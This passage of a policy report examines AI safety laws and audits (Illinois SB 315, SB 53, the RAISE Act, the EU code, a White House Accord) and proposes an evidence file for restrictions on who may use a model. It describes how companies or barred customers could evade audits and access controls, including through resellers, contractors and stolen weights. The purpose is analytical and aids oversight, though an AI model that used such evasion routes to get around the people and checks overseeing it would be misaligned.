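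The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

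SB 315 limits the audit to one section of the law, which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the ban on false statements. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting or the treatment of whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it more broadly, as an annual audit of developers' compliance.

The same section requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. If a developer promises in its framework that only verified scientists can get help with virology, the auditor should look at how staff verify them. Without that promise, the auditor has nothing to check on this point, which gives developers a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

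The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to send testers or estimate a leak rate, although nothing appears to prevent it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state attorney general also gets a redacted copy.

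All these duties apply to the company that trained the model. AWS didn't train Claude, so the three laws don't require AWS to check who buys it on Bedrock. SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but doesn't specify whether this includes files that AWS holds.

The laws also leave a large gap in incident reporting. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But in all three states, stealing a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If hackers copied Fable 5's weights, Anthropic might not have to tell any of these states until somebody was hurt. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 probably wasn't reportable either, since the group apparently used the model without getting its weights, and nobody reported an injury.

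### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act states these duties briefly, and the safety and security chapter of a July 2025 code of practice gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

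The code comes closer than the American laws to treating access as a safety matter. It lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safeguard. A developer can choose other safeguards, but those it relies on must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The code's list of risks also includes helping people carry out large-scale cyberattacks, so the limits on Mythos 5 fit more easily under the code than under SB 53.

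Under the code, a developer should state which attackers its security defences are meant to stop, including insiders, and keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights. A developer must report the theft of weights within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt. Outside evaluators should also test most of these models for dangerous abilities and assess how well the safeguards work, but they would have no particular reason to check records of who owns the customers.

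Most of this evidence goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. The Commission can demand documents and arrange its own evaluation of a model. From August 2026, the Act allows it to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee it all.

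The controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from getting into other people's computer systems. In describing them, Mascellino mentions no check on who uses the model. A company could therefore pass an audit of these controls while serving hundreds of barred customers.

In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

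The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the White House's terms as "police yourselves". Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Both sell Claude through their clouds, so an auditor following Anthropic's restrictions downstream would soon reach companies that have made no commitments under the Accord.

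The Accord is more demanding than Illinois law in one respect, because its auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls are working. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and a developer could comply fully with a poor framework.

| Instrument | What the developer publishes or files | What it has to follow | Evidence that the policy worked |
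|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its framework and restrictions on use | Its own framework | None required |
| RAISE Act | The same, in more detail | Its own framework | None required so far |
| SB 315 | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Its own framework | A yearly compliance audit from 2028, with no test of outcomes required |
| EU AI Act and code | Its framework and a report on each model, sent to the AI Office | The Act, and the code if it has signed | Tests of models and safeguards, often by outsiders |
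| White House Accord | A roadmap for its controls | Nothing legally binding | An outside assessment of controls on the model, with no completion date |

### Penalties for false claims

A developer's statements about the same restriction can carry very different legal risks. "We prohibit companies under Chinese control" is true as soon as the rule exists, even if nobody enforces it. "We check the owners of every business customer" is false if staff skip some customers, and an investigator can find that out from the files. "No barred company uses our model" is probably false for any popular model, but a prosecutor would have to find such a company to prove it.

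All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. This ban would not cover a false claim about an ownership rule unrelated to catastrophic risk, though general laws against deceiving customers or investors might apply.

The ban also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that claimed to have no barred customers without looking for any would have trouble showing that the claim was reasonable. One that had run a test and found a 4 per cent leak rate couldn't make the claim. The legally safest course is therefore to avoid both the test and the claim.

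California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue under these provisions. An Anthropic executive put the revenue lost to the company's ownership rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be about 1 per cent of that or less. The European limit of 3 per cent of revenue is a much greater threat, since it would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The European Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information.

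### Employees who report problems

An employee may know that a restriction is failing long before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

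SB 315 has similar whistleblower protections, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on general employment law.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes someone who works on biological safeguards, but it may not include an analyst who traces customers' owners, because a barred company opening an account isn't a critical safety incident. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an analyst for reporting a breach of SB 53. Someone at a reseller or contractor who noticed a barred user would usually not work for the developer, so these provisions would give them little help.

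### Assurance levels and access

An audit can mean anything from reading a few documents to months of inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because a safe model can still cause harm if the company's security or decision-making is poor.

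Auditors need more access at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues list access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To check an ownership rule, an auditor would need a lot of access to customer files but little knowledge of the model's internals. The last column of the table illustrates how the levels could apply to such a rule.

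| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasible today? | What the auditor might do for an ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides about a particular system, in a limited time | Yes, as the best of current practice | Read the rule, interview staff and review files the company selects |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word, with a wider look at the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers | Choose files from the full customer list and read internal reports of breaches |
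| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | No | Take records directly from live systems, including those of cloud platforms |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that could rule out significant deception by the company | No | Detect a second customer list that the company had hidden |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general, but an AAL-1 audit would be weak evidence that a developer follows an ownership rule. The developer could give the auditor 50 files in good order and leave out the 50 customers whose owners it never identified. At AAL-2 the auditor could choose the files, so the omitted customers should show up. The access that SB 315 grants seems broad enough for AAL-2, but the law doesn't name a level, and an auditor could satisfy it with a lower one.

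Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't by itself expose a customer who had deceived the audited company, because AAL-4, as defined, deals with deception by the company itself. To catch such a customer, the auditor would still have to investigate customers' owners independently or send testers.

### An audit at one date and over a period

Under SOC 2, a reporting system many cloud companies use, accountants issue two types of report on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months.

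Suppose 400 contractors leave a developer's projects over six months, and 20 of them keep their access to a restricted model for two weeks too long. If the departures are spread evenly, an auditor who inspects the access list on one day has about a 20 per cent chance of finding no outdated permissions. Otherwise the auditor will probably find only one or two, which look like isolated mistakes. An auditor who checks 60 departures chosen at random from the whole six months would find three late removals on average, and would have only about a 4 per cent chance of finding none.

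A company that knows the date of an inspection can fix or hide problems the day before, but it's much harder to falsify six months of records, especially if the company has regularly lodged digests of its logs with a third party.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit every year but doesn't say what period each audit must cover. The auditor has to follow generally accepted standards, but that requirement also leaves the period open. A report that didn't state the period would be hard to interpret.

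Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For a rule that restricts access based on who owns a customer, an auditor might review the method for tracing owners once a year, review it again whenever the developer adds a cloud platform, and receive a daily count of business customers whose owners nobody has identified.

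### Objections to audits

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too much may lose the contract. SB 315 forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids any payment that depends on the result. But the developer can still hire a more lenient firm the following year. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, along with waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws. A state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself, which would remove most of the conflict of interest.

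Some people who recommend more audits would gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) recommends permanent third-party oversight of American AI chips abroad, and discloses that the consultancy does such work. The US Commerce Department has approved the firm as the outside security consultant for part of a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university. The firm's interest is a reason to check its proposal carefully, but the KAUST arrangement shows that Commerce is already willing to use outside overseers.

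Developers also worry about what auditors might leak. Customer files contain trade secrets and personal data, and a full account of a company's defences would help a thief. Illinois lets developers make auditors work on site and bar them from copying documents or taking notes. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. These measures protect secrets but weaken the audit, because an auditor without notes may be unable to defend a finding that the developer later disputes. A reasonable compromise would be to let the auditor take away a cryptographic digest of each document, as with tamper-evident logs.

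The shortage of skilled auditors is probably the hardest problem to solve quickly. The White House said on 3 December that the Accord companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. SB 315 requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Those experts may understand jailbreaks well without knowing how to trace a shareholder through three holding companies, which bank investigators do routinely. Brundage and colleagues propose that firms subcontract or form consortia to cover the skills they lack. That should work for access restrictions, since most of the necessary specialists already work in banking, export-control law and security testing.

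More auditors won't help unless they have something definite to check. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need meaningful standards and could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise. A developer could start by stating one claim about its access restrictions and the evidence for every part of that claim.

### A model evidence file

No evidence could establish the claim that "barred entities cannot use this model", because a single success by a hostile state would disprove it. A testable version would be: "From January to June 2027, a barred company that spent up to $20,000 and 30 days trying had at most a 5 per cent chance, on any listed route, of getting access and keeping it for a week." By the rule of three, supporting this version would take about 60 test attempts on each route, all unsuccessful.

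The first table breaks the claim into its parts. Its last column shows how much of the evidence was public in December 2026, mostly for Claude.

| Link | Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | It covers every company it is meant to bar | The written rule and the method for tracing owners | Partly: Anthropic has published the rule but no method |
| Sign-up with the developer | Barred companies can't get accounts | Independent checks on a random sample of customers, and test applications | Partly: ID checks for some customers, but no test results |
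| Monitoring | The developer removes those that get in within a week | Time taken to find accounts that testers have planted | No: only counts of bans and of campaigns the developer found |
| Cloud platforms | Each platform applies the same rule | The platform's customer checks, and test applications through it | Partly: forms and contracts, but no test results |
| Integrators and appointed resellers | Barred companies can't get in through someone else's product | Records linking requests to users, and inspections of a random sample | Partly: contract terms, but no published inspections |
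| Contractors | Only named staff can use the model, until a set date | Staff lists matched to sessions | Nothing published |
| Unauthorised sellers | Barred companies can't buy the real model | Test purchases by authorised testers in barred places | Partly: researchers have tested sellers, but not as barred buyers |
| Weights | No copy exists outside approved machines | Outside penetration and exfiltration tests, and attestation | Partly: the methods exist, but no published results for Claude |
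| Rented chips | A barred company with a stolen copy can't rent chips to run it | Data centres' customer records, compared with total chip-hours | Partly: export licences above a high limit, and an outside consultant at KAUST |

The second table lists the conditions for relying on each part. The time limits are suggestions based on how quickly each kind of evidence is likely to go out of date.

| Link | Who can check it | How fresh it must be | What would refute it |
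|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Anyone, once the developer publishes the method | Current version | A company under barred control that the rule lets in |
| Sign-up with the developer | An auditor with the full customer list | Six months, and since the last change to the check | More successful test applications than the claim allows |
| Monitoring | An auditor who knows which accounts the testers planted | Three months | Planted accounts that regularly stay open for more than a week |
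| Cloud platforms | An auditor whom the platform admits | Six months, and before sales start on a new platform | A platform that accepts barred testers more often than the claim allows |
| Integrators and appointed resellers | The developer's auditor, if the contract allows inspection | A year, or sooner if the product opens to new users | An integrator that knowingly or repeatedly serves barred companies |
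| Contractors | An auditor with the staff lists and session records | One month | A session that matches nobody on the list |
| Unauthorised sellers | Outside testers, with the developer's help in tracing accounts | Three months | Barred testers who repeatedly buy the real model |
| Weights | Security testers working on the premises | A year, and since any major change | A copy elsewhere, or a dummy file that gets out unnoticed |
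| Rented chips | The Commerce Department or a consultant it approves | Three months | A barred company running a copied model on rented chips |

A missing record leaves a sub-claim unproved but doesn't refute it. If an integrator can't say where its users are, the auditor should mark that integrator as unknown, and the developer should leave it out of the claim that the restrictions hold. Counting unknown integrators as compliant would make the companies with the worst records look the safest.

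In 2026, journalists and Anthropic reported events that would have been evidence against several parts of such a file for Claude. Ant's staff reportedly used corporate accounts through a Singapore entity. Alibaba moved its traffic to new accounts after a ban, and outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. A developer in this position could still make a narrower claim about the access routes where its restrictions had held, provided it named the routes where they had failed.

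No single company could complete the file. The developer would have to write inspection rights into its contracts with platforms and integrators, and the Commerce Department would have to supply the evidence on chips or confirm that someone had checked it.

A developer could give much of the file legal force by including it in the framework that the state laws require, at least for restrictions that reduce catastrophic risks. The developer would then have to comply with what it had written, and the Illinois auditor would have to check that it did. Few developers are likely to do this voluntarily while their competitors promise less. The RAISE Act lets New York's new office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office might be able to ask every large developer for such a file without a new law, though nobody has yet tested how far that power extends.
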